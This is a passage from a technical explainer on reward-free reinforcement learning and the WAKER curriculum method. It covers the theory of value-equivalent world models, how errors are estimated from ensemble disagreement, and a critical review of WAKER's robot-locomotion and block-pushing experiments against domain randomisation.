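These leading terms can be badly misleading at ordinary accuracies, where lower-order terms can be much larger. In Jin and colleagues' upper bound, the leading term comes to 100 billion episodes here, but the lower-order term, S⁴AH⁷/ε, comes to 20 quadrillion. The bound of Li and colleagues has a similar term. Ridel and Cohen reduced it to S²AH⁴/ε, or 2 billion episodes, which is still more than the 1 billion that suffices for arbitrary rewards. So for this example, their proof doesn't establish any saving from having few tasks. A saving appears once ε drops below about 0.1, and it approaches the full factor of S only when ε is far below 0.001. For a short list of tasks, not knowing the reward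 therefore requires no extra episodes in the limit of high accuracy, but this remains unproven at the rough accuracy most people would settle for.

### Models that only have to get values right

The case for reward-driven training can go further and question why a model should predict the next state accurately at all. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from how a planner uses a model. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, one step of planning computes

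T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

where r is the reward for the action π takes in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in the sets. A planner restricted to those sets cannot tell the models apart, however different their predictions are.

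Suppose the walker stands in front of a screen showing random pictures. If the body has 100 possible states and the screen has 50, there are 5,000 combinations. With four actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 100 million entries, while a table for the body alone has 40,000. If the pictures don't affect the body and the reward depends only on the body, the smaller table gives the correct value of every policy that ignores the screen. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) criticizes classical model learning more generally for taking no account of how the model will be used, which may lead it to model irrelevant aspects of the environment.

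The saving matters most when the model is too small to represent the whole environment. Grimm and colleagues prove that fitting the observed transitions as well as possible can lead to the wrong model even when a value-equivalent one is available. They also trained both kinds of model with limited capacity on data from random actions, in two small grid games and a pole-balancing task. Policies from the value-equivalent models did better, and in the grid games the advantage was largest when capacity was most limited. They interpret MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned model, as an application of the same principle.

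However, a model fitted to one reward may be useless for the next. Suppose a long stride ends in a run, worth 10, or a fall, worth 0, with equal probability. A model that predicts the stride always ends in a slow walk, worth 5, is wrong about every outcome but has the right expected value. If a new task makes the slow walk worth 10 and both the run and the fall worth 0, the model predicts a value of 10 when the true value is 0. Similarly, a later task may require the walker to stop when the picture on the screen turns red, but the small table does not record color.

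Grimm and colleagues' own results support this reply. Each policy or function added to the sets can only rule out models, and with enough of them only the true model is left. In the 100-state example, a complete model has 39,600 free numbers, 99 for each pair of state and action. One value function, checked for every action, gives at most 400 equations, and a hundred linearly independent value functions determine the model completely. Value equivalence is therefore no less demanding than accuracy when the model must cover every reward, though it might be much less demanding when the model only has to cover five similar tasks.

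Data collection raises a separate problem that a better loss function cannot fix. Li and colleagues point out that exploration guided by a reward concentrates on the parts of the environment that matter for that reward, which may suit a very different task poorly. An agent that only practised standing could thus learn a fully predictive model and still know little about running. Dreamer-type models can have this problem. Their image decoder makes them reproduce the screen whether or not a reward steers exploration, so collecting data with a reward changes which parts of the environment they have seen but does not turn them into value-equivalent models.

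### What competence at many goals requires

If a hundred value functions determine a model, then an agent trained on enough different goals should learn the dynamics accurately, even without being trained to predict anything. Richens and colleagues proved this under strict assumptions, with the error bound for the recovered transition probabilities given in the previous section. The environment must have finitely many states, the agent must observe the state in full, and the dynamics must never change. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which excludes, for example, a robot that can permanently damage itself. The agent must act deterministically and be competent at every goal made up of at most n sub-goals.

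The proof uses only a small part of that last assumption, about n simple either-or goals for each transition. But Nayebi notes that this adds up to on the order of nAS² goals, which is about 2 million for S = 100 states, A = 4 actions and n = 50. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that were competent at only some goals, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

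Nayebi's theorem covers this case better, because it assumes only low average regret and allows random policies. But its guarantee can be very weak. Suppose 100 next states are equally likely, so each has a true probability of 0.01. With n = 50 and an average regret of 2%, Nayebi's bound on the average error is about 0.08 at best, while a model that set every probability to zero would have an average error of 0.01. The bound improves on that only when each goal involves roughly a thousand attempts at a transition and average regret is below about 0.1%, so the theorem supports the claim that "general agents contain world models" only for very general and very good agents.

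The choice of goals matters as much as their number. An agent that thinks an outcome has a 60% chance and one that thinks it has a 90% chance will both bet on it at even odds, and Nayebi proves that perfect play on such bets can still leave the probabilities undetermined. Bets on the same outcome at a range of odds reveal them. This is a reason to train on goals that force different trade-offs rather than on many goals that depend on the same yes-or-no judgement. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) reaches a similarly limited conclusion, that agents competent over a fixed distribution of tasks have policies that encode a partial world model.

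Nayebi's results on memory are closer to the walker's situation. Suppose the current image looks the same on smooth and rough ground, and the agent must bet on whether it will still be upright after ten fast steps. The chance of staying upright is 80% on smooth ground and 20% on rough. If the agent's memory does not distinguish the two cases, it must give the same answer in both, so on average it wins 50% of its bets instead of the achievable 80%, a loss of 37.5%. An agent with low regret on many such tasks must therefore remember which terrain it is on, but it does not have to if no task depends on the terrain.

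Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals in a familiar one. In their example, one feature of the state, X, influences another, Y, within a single time step. Transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal in that environment, but they are usually just as consistent with Y influencing X. An agent that must adapt when something changes how X or Y behaves needs to know which feature influences the other. Training on many tasks in one environment is therefore no substitute for training in a range of environments, whether or not rewards guide the training.

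### From finite tables to neural world models

None of these rates gives a useful estimate for the walker if we plug in its number of states. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, so the count of possible images has nearly 30,000 digits, and a bound that grows with that count or its square is too large to be useful. Even for the toy example with one known reward, the leading term gives about 10 million steps, more than the 7.4 million that Rigter and colleagues' walker gets in total. Neural world models learn from so little data because they generalise across similar terrains, which a table cannot do.

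The factor of S may come from the tabular setting. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) studies exploration in linear Markov decision processes, where the transition probabilities are linear in known features. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that, in this linear setting, learning without the reward is no harder than learning with it. Shared structure can thus remove the penalty for not knowing the reward. This is a reason to doubt that the tabular penalty carries over to latent spaces learned from images, but it doesn't prove that the penalty vanishes there, because such a space is not a known set of linear features.

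Neural agents also lack the coverage guarantee that the tabular proofs rely on, because they follow an intrinsic reward instead of running a separate search for each state. Unlike a table, which has empty cells where data are missing, a network still returns a prediction there. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) warns that learned simulators can be severely wrong outside their training data. How much a neural agent loses through reward-free exploration therefore has to be measured, and Keller and colleagues are among those who have compared such agents with reward-trained ones.

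For a curriculum over terrains, the most important gap in the tabular guarantees is that they define success by the average return over starting conditions, which include the randomly drawn terrain. Uniform sampling picks the most complex terrain only about once in 45 episodes, so a policy in the worked example could lose 9 of the 10 available points there, be perfect everywhere else, and still meet the target of ε = 0.2.

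## How WAKER chooses its training environments

WAKER (Weighted Acquisition of Knowledge across Environments for Robustness) sends the agent more often to terrains where it estimates that the world model's error is large, instead of sampling terrains uniformly. On a conference slide, Rigter and colleagues summarize the effect as more data for more complex environments. This is only a tendency, because the algorithm uses the model's uncertainty rather than a measure of complexity. As a result, nobody has to rank the terrains by difficulty in advance.

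### The training loop

WAKER keeps two stores, called buffers. The data buffer holds the agent's experience, and the error buffer holds one error estimate for each environment setting the agent has visited. Training repeats five steps:

1. With probability 0.2, WAKER draws a setting θ by domain randomisation. Otherwise it draws one from the error buffer, favouring settings with high estimates.
2. The exploration policy acts in that environment for one episode, which goes into the data buffer.
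3. The world model, a DreamerV2, trains on sequences from the data buffer.
4. WAKER encodes stored sequences into latent states and runs the exploration policy from each state for 15 imagined steps.
5. The disagreement among ten small networks along those imagined steps updates the error estimate for the setting each sequence came from. The same imagined steps train the exploration policy.

The implementation runs steps 3 to 5 once every eight real steps. Each time, it takes 16 sequences of 50 steps, which gives 800 starting states and 12,000 imagined steps, or 1,500 imagined steps for each real one.

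Because WAKER estimates error from imagined steps, it can update its estimate for a terrain without collecting new data there. The imagined steps start from states that encode real walking on that terrain, so the model's predictions continue on the same kind of ground. If data from one terrain improve the model's predictions on a similar one, the estimates for both can fall.

New terrains enter the error buffer only through the random draws in step 1. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a walker run has about 7,400 episodes, and roughly 1,500 of them introduce a new pair of amplitude and length scale. The rest reuse a pair already in the buffer, although the generator generates new hills each time.

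### Disagreement in place of error

The regret bound calls for the distance between the learned dynamics T̂ and the exact dynamics T, but nobody knows T. Rigter and colleagues therefore train an ensemble of N = 10 networks alongside the world model. Each network takes a latent state z and an action a and predicts the next latent state. Write μᵢ(z, a) for the average prediction of network i. The error estimate for a setting is then

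error(θ) ≈ average over imagined (z, a) in θ of Var{μ₁(z, a), …, μ_N(z, a)}

The variance is the usual one:

Var = 1/(N − 1) × the sum over i of (μᵢ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the mean of the N predictions. Suppose five networks predict that the walker's foot will be at a height of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 cm. The variance is 2.5. After more landings on similar slopes, they might predict 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10.1 and 10.2 cm, and the variance drops to 0.025. The networks disagree at first because they start from different random weights and see the data in a different order.

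This variance can rank terrains by how much the model probably still has to learn. It cannot replace the total variation distance in the regret bound, because it can exceed 1 and depends on the scale of the latent state. The ranking can also be wrong if all ten networks make the same wrong prediction.

Rigter and colleagues also trained a single world model on two very different domains, the walker and Clean Up, a simulated arena in which a robot pushes coloured blocks to goal areas. The typical size of the disagreement could differ between the two for reasons unrelated to how well the model had learned them, so they had to normalise the estimates for each domain separately before pooling them.

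### How Plan2Explore finds uncertain states

A walker on steep ground collects little useful data if it lies still, so WAKER also needs a policy for exploring within each episode. By default, it uses Plan2Explore, which *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* introduced (Sekar, Rybkin et al., 2020). The policy's intrinsic reward at each imagined step is the ensemble's disagreement, measured as the variance of the ensemble's predictions. Dreamer's usual learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the total of this reward over future steps, just as it would with a reward for running.

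The policy can therefore learn to pass through familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one. For example, the ensemble's predictions may agree for slow steps but differ for the walker's jump off a ridge. A policy optimised over several steps learns to climb the ridge first. The agent then climbs and jumps in the real environment, and the new data reduce the disagreement about such jumps. The intrinsic reward for them falls, and the policy shifts to other behaviour.

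Many earlier curiosity methods rewarded the agent for a surprising state only after it had reached that state, when it already had the data and the state was less novel. Sekar and colleagues tested the value of looking ahead by building a variant of Plan2Explore that cannot plan to reach states more than one step away from the stored data. After 3.5 million steps without a task reward, they trained task policies zero-shot in the resulting world models. Plan2Explore scored 911 on walking and the variant 539. The gap was much larger on running with the cheetah, another simulated robot (784 against 9), but small on swinging up a pole (760 against 701). With only three runs per experiment, the small gap is weak evidence, but the large one is hard to attribute to chance.

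Sekar and colleagues also justify disagreement as an approximation to *information gain*, the amount that the agent expects to learn about the right model parameters w from the next observation h:

I(h; w | s, a) = H(h | s, a) − H(h | w, s, a)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and s is the current latent state. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next observation. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the right parameters, so it reflects chance. Each network in the ensemble predicts a bell curve of the same fixed width, which makes the second term constant. The first term grows as the centres of the curves move apart. It has no convenient formula, so Sekar and colleagues use the variance of the centres instead.

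Because the width is fixed, this measure only covers information about the average outcome. Suppose one network predicts that the foot always lands in the middle of a ledge, and another predicts that it lands on the left or right edge with equal probability. Their averages are identical, so their disagreement is zero, even though they describe very different dynamics. Information gain itself would count that difference. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) lists an alternative called VIME, which directly rewards information gain about the learned dynamics.

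WAKER modifies Plan2Explore by using ten networks instead of five and by training them to predict the entire next latent state. Plan2Explore's networks predict the encoder's features for the next image, a list of 1,024 numbers. Sekar and colleagues chose this target after trying three versions that predicted parts or all of the latent state, which worked less well. Rigter and colleagues chose the whole latent state because their bound concerns errors in all of it. Their choice fits the theory better but may not improve exploration.

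WAKER can also run with a policy that acts at random. The error estimate for a terrain then covers only the states that random actions reach in imagination, which for a walker probably include a lot of falling and very little running. This estimate is much further from the largest error any policy could find, which the bound requires.

### WAKER-M: go where the error is large

WAKER comes in two versions, which differ in what the error buffer holds. WAKER-M uses the magnitude of the estimate. Single estimates are noisy, so WAKER-M keeps a running average for each setting:

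new average = 0.9999 × old average + 0.0001 × latest estimate

The weight of the old estimates halves after about 6,900 new ones. Before each draw, WAKER-M standardises the averages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then draws a setting from a Boltzmann distribution, in which a setting with standardised error x has a probability proportional to exp(x/η). WAKER-M sets the temperature η to 1. Lowering η would favour high errors more strongly, until the setting with the largest error was almost always selected, while a very high η would make the draws nearly uniform.

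Suppose the buffer holds three terrains: flat with an error of 0.2, rolling with 0.3 and steep with 0.7. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.216, so the standardised errors are −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. Their exponentials are 0.40, 0.63 and 4.01, which give the flat terrain about 8% of the Boltzmann draws, the rolling terrain 12.5% and the steep terrain 80%. One episode in five uses a random draw instead. If those draws are uniform over the same three terrains, the overall shares are 13%, 17% and 70%.

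A real buffer holds many more terrains, so no single one dominates like this. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 10% of terrains with the highest errors get about 39% of the Boltzmann draws. Once the random draws are included, they get about a third of all episodes, so most of the data still comes from other terrains.

Standardising makes the rule independent of the scale of the errors. If all three errors in the example fell to a tenth of their size, the shares would stay the same, so the temperature doesn't need retuning for each domain. The drawback is that tiny differences between errors can affect the shares as much as large ones. Errors of 0.398, 0.399 and 0.403 have the same standardised values as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, so WAKER-M would still send the agent to the third terrain in 70% of episodes, although the model is about equally good on all three.

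### WAKER-R: go where the error is falling

WAKER-R uses the rate at which the error falls. Every 10,000 environment steps, it subtracts each setting's current running average from its previous one. These differences are tiny because the averages change slowly, so WAKER-R smooths them again, with a weight of 0.95 on the old value. Half the weight then falls on roughly the last 135,000 steps.

WAKER-R also normalises differently from WAKER-M. It divides each rate by the mean absolute rate over all settings, without subtracting the mean. If the error falls equally fast in every setting, each setting gets the value 1 and WAKER-R draws uniformly, as domain randomisation does, whereas WAKER-M draws uniformly only if all the errors are exactly equal. WAKER-R uses a temperature of 0.5.

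If the estimated error on the three terrains in the example has recently fallen by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, the mean fall is 0.02 and the normalised rates are 0.5, 1.5 and 1. Dividing these rates by the temperature of 0.5 gives 1, 3 and 2, and the Boltzmann shares are about 9%, 67% and 24%. The shares in the table also include the random draws.

| Terrain | Error | Recent fall in error | Share under WAKER-M | Share under WAKER-R |
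|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.2 | 0.01 | 13% | 14% |
| Rolling | 0.3 | 0.03 | 17% | 60% |
| Steep | 0.7 | 0.02 | 70% | 26% |

WAKER-M concentrates on the steep terrain because the model's error is largest there. WAKER-R chooses the rolling terrain more often because the model is improving fastest there, even though the error is less than half as large as on the steep terrain.

### Learning progress as an older idea

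WAKER-R applies an idea called *learning progress*, which is about as old as artificial curiosity. According to *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), Schmidhuber's first curious systems, from 1990, were rewarded in proportion to a predictor's error, on the optimistic assumption that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. Follow-up work in 1991 rewarded improvements in the predictor instead, because a system rewarded for error can get stuck on noise, or on patterns too complex for its predictor, where the error stays high forever. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), which uses learning progress to choose tasks, also traces the idea to 1991.

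*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) calls the two approaches error maximisation and progress maximisation. Under error maximisation, a robot might keep running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. Simple versions of progress maximisation also have a flaw. If a robot switches from an activity with an average error of 0.7 to one with an error of 0.2, it earns a large reward for the drop of 0.5, although it has learned nothing. Comparing errors only within similar situations fixes this, and WAKER-R does so by tracking the error of each setting separately.

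Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, used learning progress to choose which task a network should train on next. One of their measures, *prediction gain*, is the network's loss on a training example before it learns from that example minus the loss afterwards. Their sampling rule has the same form as WAKER's. With N tasks and a weight wₖ that rises with the progress on task k, the probability of choosing that task is

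(1 − ε) × exp(wₖ) / (sum of exp(w) over all tasks) + ε/N

WAKER chooses environments from a mix of a Boltzmann distribution and a uniform distribution, with a uniform share of ε = 0.2. The method of Graves and colleagues halved the time needed to reach a satisfactory level in some cases. Their algorithm measures progress only on the task it has just chosen, while WAKER can update its estimates for many settings from stored data.

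The old objection to error maximisation only partly applies to WAKER-M, because disagreement, unlike prediction error, should fade even on noisy terrain. But if the network is too small to learn a terrain's dynamics, disagreement there may stay high, and WAKER-M will keep choosing that terrain. WAKER-R would switch to others, but it would also undersample a terrain where the error is large and falling slowly, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to reduce the largest error. Rigter and colleagues expected WAKER-M to be more robust for this reason, and it did better in their experiments.

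WAKER-R may also sample an environment too rarely after the exploration policy discovers new behaviour there. Suppose the policy learns to jump, and the ensemble's predictions disagree about landings on steep ground. The error estimate for that terrain rises, so its rate of fall becomes negative. If the falls in the example were 0.01, 0.03 and −0.02, the steep terrain would get less than 1% of the Boltzmann draws, just when the model has the most to learn there.

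The two versions produced different curricula. On the walker, WAKER-M sampled almost uniformly for the first 300,000 steps and then favoured high amplitudes and short length scales for the rest of the run. WAKER-R sampled uniformly for about two million steps and shifted to complex terrain only after the model had stopped improving on simple ground. The robot of Oudeyer and colleagues likewise spent time on easy activities before it moved to harder ones. In Clean Up, however, WAKER-R started with the largest arenas and the most blocks and later sampled more evenly, which shows that a curriculum based on learning progress doesn't have to run from easy to hard.

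### Adding a reward afterwards

Once it has a reward function, WAKER follows the usual reward-free procedure, as Sekar and colleagues did. It labels the stored steps with rewards, trains a reward predictor on those labels, and then uses imagined experience to train a single task policy for all terrains. The imagined training starts from states in the data buffer, which WAKER has filled with more steep terrain than domain randomisation would. A task policy therefore gets a more accurate model of steep terrain and also practises there more often. Both could make the policy more robust, but the theory behind WAKER covers only the effect of the more accurate model. An experiment could separate the two effects by training task policies in the same world model from two sets of starting states, one weighted as WAKER collected them and one balanced across terrains.

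The task reward had a small influence on the design of WAKER. To choose the temperature for each version, Rigter and colleagues tried 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with two runs of five million steps in Clean Up. They kept the value that gave the best CVaR on sorting blocks by colour and used the same temperatures in every domain. They left the random share at 0.2 without tuning it. Data collection in each run was still reward-free, but the sorting results in Clean Up may slightly overstate WAKER's performance.

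### Limits of the design

Rigter and colleagues say the discrete error buffer is an obstacle to larger problems. Clean Up has only 35 combinations of arena size, number of blocks and colours, so the buffer can hold them all. For the walker, 1,500 terrains cover two continuous parameters about as densely as a 39 by 39 grid. With ten parameters, 1,500 terrains would cover them only as densely as a grid with about two values for each. The buffer cannot estimate the error for a setting the agent has never visited, even if the agent has visited very similar ones. Rigter and colleagues plan to replace the buffer with a learned function that estimates uncertainty across the whole space of settings.

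The other limit Rigter and colleagues acknowledge is that WAKER relies on the exploration policy. If the policy never gets the walker to its feet on steep ground, the error estimate may not reveal this gap in the training data, because it comes from steps imagined under the same policy. As a remedy, they suggest using WAKER for reward-free pretraining and then fine-tuning on a specific task.

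## Experiments testing WAKER against random and hand-made curricula

Rigter and colleagues tested WAKER by training world models with the same architecture, exploration policy and training budget, changing only the rule for picking the next environment. WAKER-M, which favours environments with high estimated error, led to policies that performed better in hard environments than those from domain randomisation. The margin was wide when the robot had to push blocks, modest on most terrain tasks and absent on a few. None of the rival methods used a reward, so the experiments cannot show how much an agent loses by exploring without one.

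### Four domains and fourteen tasks

Terrain Walker has a two-legged robot on random hills and the five tasks already described. Terrain Hopper has a one-legged robot on the same kind of ground, and its three tasks are hopping forwards, hopping backwards and standing. In Clean Up, a robot pushes green and blue blocks around an arena that the agent sees from above. The three tasks are to push each block to the goal area of its own colour, push each to the goal area of the opposite colour, and push them all to the blue goal area. Car Clean Up has the same arenas and tasks, but the robot is a small car that steers by driving its two wheels at different speeds.

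Terrain scores range from 0 to 1,000. In the two block-pushing domains, the score is the fraction of blocks in the right place when the episode ends.

Each training run lasted six days on one GPU, which allowed 7.4 million environment steps in the terrain domains and 8.2 million in the block-pushing domains. Rigter and colleagues repeated each run with five random seeds. They then trained task policies zero-shot in the finished world models and scored each policy mainly by CVaR at 10% over 100 environments drawn from the default distribution.

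They also tested the policies in three kinds of out-of-distribution environment:

- **Steep:** hills with a length scale of 0.15, a quarter shorter than the shortest in training.
- **Stairs:** steps instead of rolling ground.
- **Extra block:** the largest arena with five blocks, when training never had more than four.

### The rival curricula

Domain randomisation is the main baseline, and there are three others:

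- **Gradual expansion** draws a new setting in 20% of episodes. In the rest, it draws from the default distribution but only among settings the agent has already seen.
- **The re-weighting oracle** uses domain randomisation in 20% of episodes and spends the other 80% on the most complex settings. These are the steep, jagged corner of the terrain range and, in the block-pushing domains, the largest arenas with four blocks.
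- **The hardest-environment oracle** always uses the single most complex setting, which is the highest and narrowest hills or the largest arena with two blocks of each colour.

The last two are "oracles" because they require knowing in advance which environments are hardest. Gradual expansion needs no such knowledge. It is a useful control because it returns to old settings in most episodes, as WAKER does, but without error estimates. It scored about as well as domain randomisation (0.426 against 0.397 on sorting in Clean Up, and 741 against 749 on walking), so revisiting old settings alone does not explain WAKER's gains.

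### Scores in the worst tenth of tests

The table gives CVaR at 10% for eight of the fourteen tasks. All the agents in it explored with Plan2Explore.

| Task | WAKER-M | WAKER-R | Domain randomisation | Re-weighting oracle | Hardest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, sort | 0.711 | 0.643 | 0.397 | 0.482 | 0.240 |
| Clean Up, push | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.590 | 0.596 | 0.262 |
| Car Clean Up, sort | 0.894 | 0.815 | 0.665 | 0.624 | 0.041 |
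| Walker, walk | 818 | 805 | 749 | 792 | 543 |
| Walker, run | 313 | 303 | 280 | 306 | 223 |
| Walker, stand | 941 | 945 | 937 | 923 | 829 |
| Hopper, hop | 342 | 301 | 279 | 346 | 223 |
| Hopper, stand | 640 | 699 | 662 | 657 | 507 |

WAKER-M scored higher than domain randomisation on 13 of the 14 tasks. Its gain of 0.314 on sorting in Clean Up is about three times the standard deviation between runs. Walking improved by 69 points, or 9%. WAKER-M scored 22 points lower on standing with the hopper, but that difference means little because the standard deviations are 68 and 52 points. The walker already stands and flips almost perfectly under domain randomisation, so a better curriculum can't improve those tasks much.

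WAKER-R, which favours environments where the error is falling, beat domain randomisation on 12 tasks but did worse than WAKER-M on 12, as Rigter and colleagues had expected.

They also pooled all the tasks and estimated the probability that a WAKER run beats a domain-randomisation run. For both versions of WAKER, the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 0.5. These intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because tasks in the same domain share a world model, so each method's 70 scores come from only 20 trained models.

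The most striking gain is on the task that Rigter and colleagues used to tune WAKER's temperature. Tuning probably explains little of that gain, though, because WAKER-M also scored 0.894 against 0.665 on sorting in Car Clean Up, where they did no tuning.

### The empty arenas in Clean Up

A bigger reason for caution about the block-pushing results is that the baseline, domain randomisation, wastes almost half its episodes on arenas with no blocks, where an agent can learn nothing about pushing them. In Clean Up, it first draws an arena size from 0 to 4, then a number of blocks from zero up to that size, and then the colours. About 46% of episodes therefore have no blocks, and only 4% have four.

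WAKER would avoid much of this waste even if its error estimates were useless. Its buffer holds one entry for each of the 35 settings, so if all the estimates were equal, WAKER would sample those settings uniformly in 80% of episodes and use domain randomisation in the rest. Empty arenas would then take up about 21% of episodes instead of 46%, and arenas with four blocks about 12% instead of 4%. Some of the gain in Clean Up could come from this shift alone. The study does not measure how much, because it has no baseline that samples the 35 settings equally often, and gradual expansion keeps the default proportions.

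This problem does not arise on terrain, where the buffer's entries are drawn uniformly at random. The terrain results are therefore cleaner evidence that the error estimates help, but the gains there are smaller.

Empty arenas also inflate the average scores, because an arena without blocks counts as a complete success. A robot that never touched a block would average about 0.46. On sorting in Clean Up, WAKER-M averaged 0.973 over all 100 tests and domain randomisation averaged 0.929. Excluding the empty arenas lowers these averages to roughly 0.95 and 0.87, which widens the gap between the two methods.

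### Average performance

Rigter and colleagues conclude that WAKER improves robustness without lowering average performance. When they pool all the tasks, WAKER-M's average is significantly better than that of domain randomisation. This is surprisingly good, because domain randomisation trains on exactly the distribution used to compute the average.

The pooled result does not show how the domains differed. In the block-pushing domains, WAKER-M had the higher average on every task. On the sorting task in Clean Up, about 70% of the improvement in the average came from the ten worst tests, so most of it was already counted in the robustness result. In the terrain domains, WAKER-M had the lower average on five of the eight tasks. Four of those differences were between 1% and 2%, and the fifth was on standing with the hopper, where the average fell from 794 to 729, though WAKER-M's runs varied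 a lot.

The walker's running task shows the trade-off. WAKER-M gained 33 points in the worst ten tests but lost about 8 in the other 90, which lowered its overall average by 4 points. This kind of trade-off is expected from a curriculum that moves data from easy terrain to hard terrain. The overall loss is small, and anyone who cares about hard terrain would probably accept it.

### Hand-made curricula

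The hardest-environment oracle did badly, as the theory predicts for training on a single setting. On the worst tenth of tests, it scored 543 on walking, about 200 points below domain randomisation. Its average over all 100 terrains was 653, against 900 for domain randomisation, so it also failed on ground that other agents found easy. It scored almost the same, 633, on terrain steeper than any in training, because it had learned to walk on steep hills and little else. The exception was flipping, where it had the best score of any method (963).

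The re-weighting oracle is a much stronger baseline. On terrain it roughly matches WAKER-M, scoring 346 against 342 on hopping, 306 against 313 on running and 792 against 818 on walking. Someone who knows that jagged hills are hard can therefore get most of WAKER's benefit on terrain with a fixed rule and no error estimates.

The same approach did much worse in the block-pushing domains. It scored 0.482 on sorting in Clean Up, and in Car Clean Up it scored slightly below domain randomisation. Rigter and colleagues suggest that it does not sample diversely enough, which is plausible, because only about 10% of its episodes use arenas with one to three blocks. They conclude that designing a curriculum by hand is difficult even with expert knowledge. But they tried only one set of weights in each type of domain, and a less extreme set, with perhaps half the episodes on three or four blocks, might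 have done far better.

Rigter and colleagues claim in one published abstract that WAKER outperforms several baselines, but in the abstract in the official conference record they mention only naive domain randomisation. The narrower claim fits the results better.

### Unfamiliar environments

The next table shows average scores in the out-of-distribution tests, with the tasks in each domain averaged together.

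| Test | WAKER-M | WAKER-R | Domain randomisation | Re-weighting oracle | Hardest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, extra block | 0.530 | 0.479 | 0.329 | 0.515 | 0.475 |
| Car Clean Up, extra block | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.598 | 0.695 | 0.676 |
| Walker, steep | 660 | 648 | 603 | 674 | 665 |
| Walker, stairs | 666 | 673 | 623 | 684 | 642 |
| Hopper, steep | 322 | 299 | 260 | 300 | 297 |
| Hopper, stairs | 398 | 417 | 404 | 396 | 334 |

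WAKER-M beat domain randomisation in every test except stairs with the hopper. Averaging over tasks makes some gains look smaller than they are. On steep terrain, the walker's score for walking rose from 513 to 631, but the average includes standing and flipping, which hardly changed.

The steep and extra-block tests are more extreme versions of the sharp hills and crowded arenas that WAKER already favours, so an agent that spends more time on those environments trains on conditions closer to the tests. The hardest-environment oracle, which uses no error estimates and did poorly in ordinary environments, also beat domain randomisation in all four of these tests. The results therefore show that practice on complex environments helps with slightly more complex ones, but they are weaker evidence of broader generalisation.

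Stairs are a better test of that because they differ from the training hills in shape, not just in degree, and the results on them are mixed. WAKER-M raised the walker's scores by 43 points on average, with most of the gain in walking forwards and backwards. For the hopper, it raised the hopping score from 251 to 292 but lowered the standing score from 772 to 721, so there was no overall gain.

### Exploration matters more than the curriculum

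Rigter and colleagues repeated the comparison with agents that explored by acting at random, and scores on several tasks fell sharply. In Clean Up, no method scored above 0.01 on either sorting task in the worst tenth of tests. The hopper learned nothing useful under any curriculum, scoring about 10 on hopping forwards, compared with 342 for WAKER-M with Plan2Explore. The walker's scores for walking fell to between 224 and 244.

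WAKER-M still had a small advantage where the agent learned something. It scored 0.433 against 0.337 on sorting in Car Clean Up, and 370 against 311 on walking backwards with the walker. But the choice of exploration policy made a far larger difference than the choice of environments, because the terrain matters little if the robot never gets moving. Under domain randomisation, replacing random actions with Plan2Explore raised the walking score by 525 points. Replacing domain randomisation with WAKER-M added another 69.

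### Did the world models improve?

WAKER is meant to make policies more robust by choosing data that reduce the world model's worst errors. Rigter and colleagues tested directly whether it reduces those errors. They recorded 200 trajectories in each of 200 random environments, had each world model predict every next image, and measured the squared difference from the real image. They then averaged the errors over the worst tenth of trajectories.

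WAKER generally had lower errors than domain randomisation, with a large difference in the block-pushing domains and a small one on terrain. The policy scores followed the same pattern. This supports the rationale but does not prove it, because WAKER's task policies were also trained more in imagination on hard terrain.

When a random policy produced the test trajectories, models trained on random exploration tended to have lower errors than those trained with Plan2Explore, but they led to far worse task policies. A model can predict random movement accurately and still be useless for a task such as running, so its accuracy has to be measured on the kind of behaviour the task needs.

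### One model for two domains

In a final experiment, Rigter and colleagues trained a single world model on both Clean Up and Terrain Walker for 8 million steps. WAKER-M chose the domain as well as the setting, while domain randomisation picked each domain half the time. The robots have different numbers of controls, so the Clean Up robot had extra controls that did nothing.

The paper reports that WAKER-M did better than domain randomisation in both ordinary and out-of-distribution tests. The evidence for the walker is thin. In the worst tenth of tests, WAKER-M scored 539 against 499 on walking, with standard deviations above 40, and 195 against 193 on running. On stairs the two methods scored almost the same. Sharing a world model across domains also lowered scores considerably. WAKER-M had scored 818 on walking when the model covered only the walker, whereas here the domains had to share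 both the network and the training steps.

Normalising the error estimates separately in each domain made this experiment possible, but it also limits what the experiment can show. It gives the estimates in every domain the same mean and spread, so WAKER can still rank terrains by the model's estimated error, but it cannot compare the model's error at walking with its error at pushing blocks. A curriculum for a very general world model would need to compare errors across domains. Rigter and colleagues regard better-calibrated uncertainty as a separate research problem.

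### When the hard environments are easy to spot

In all four domains, the environments with high estimated error also look complicated, so a person can order them at a glance. This weakens the experiments as a test of WAKER. On terrain, a fixed, hand-made rule did about as well as WAKER.

WAKER should be most valuable where no such order is obvious. For example, if the friction of the ground, the strength of the motors and the weight of the robot's torso all varied, the worst combination might lie somewhere in the middle of their ranges. A fixed rule that favours extreme values would miss that combination, but WAKER might find it. The existing experiments vary only two parameters on terrain and three in the arenas, and do not include a case like this.

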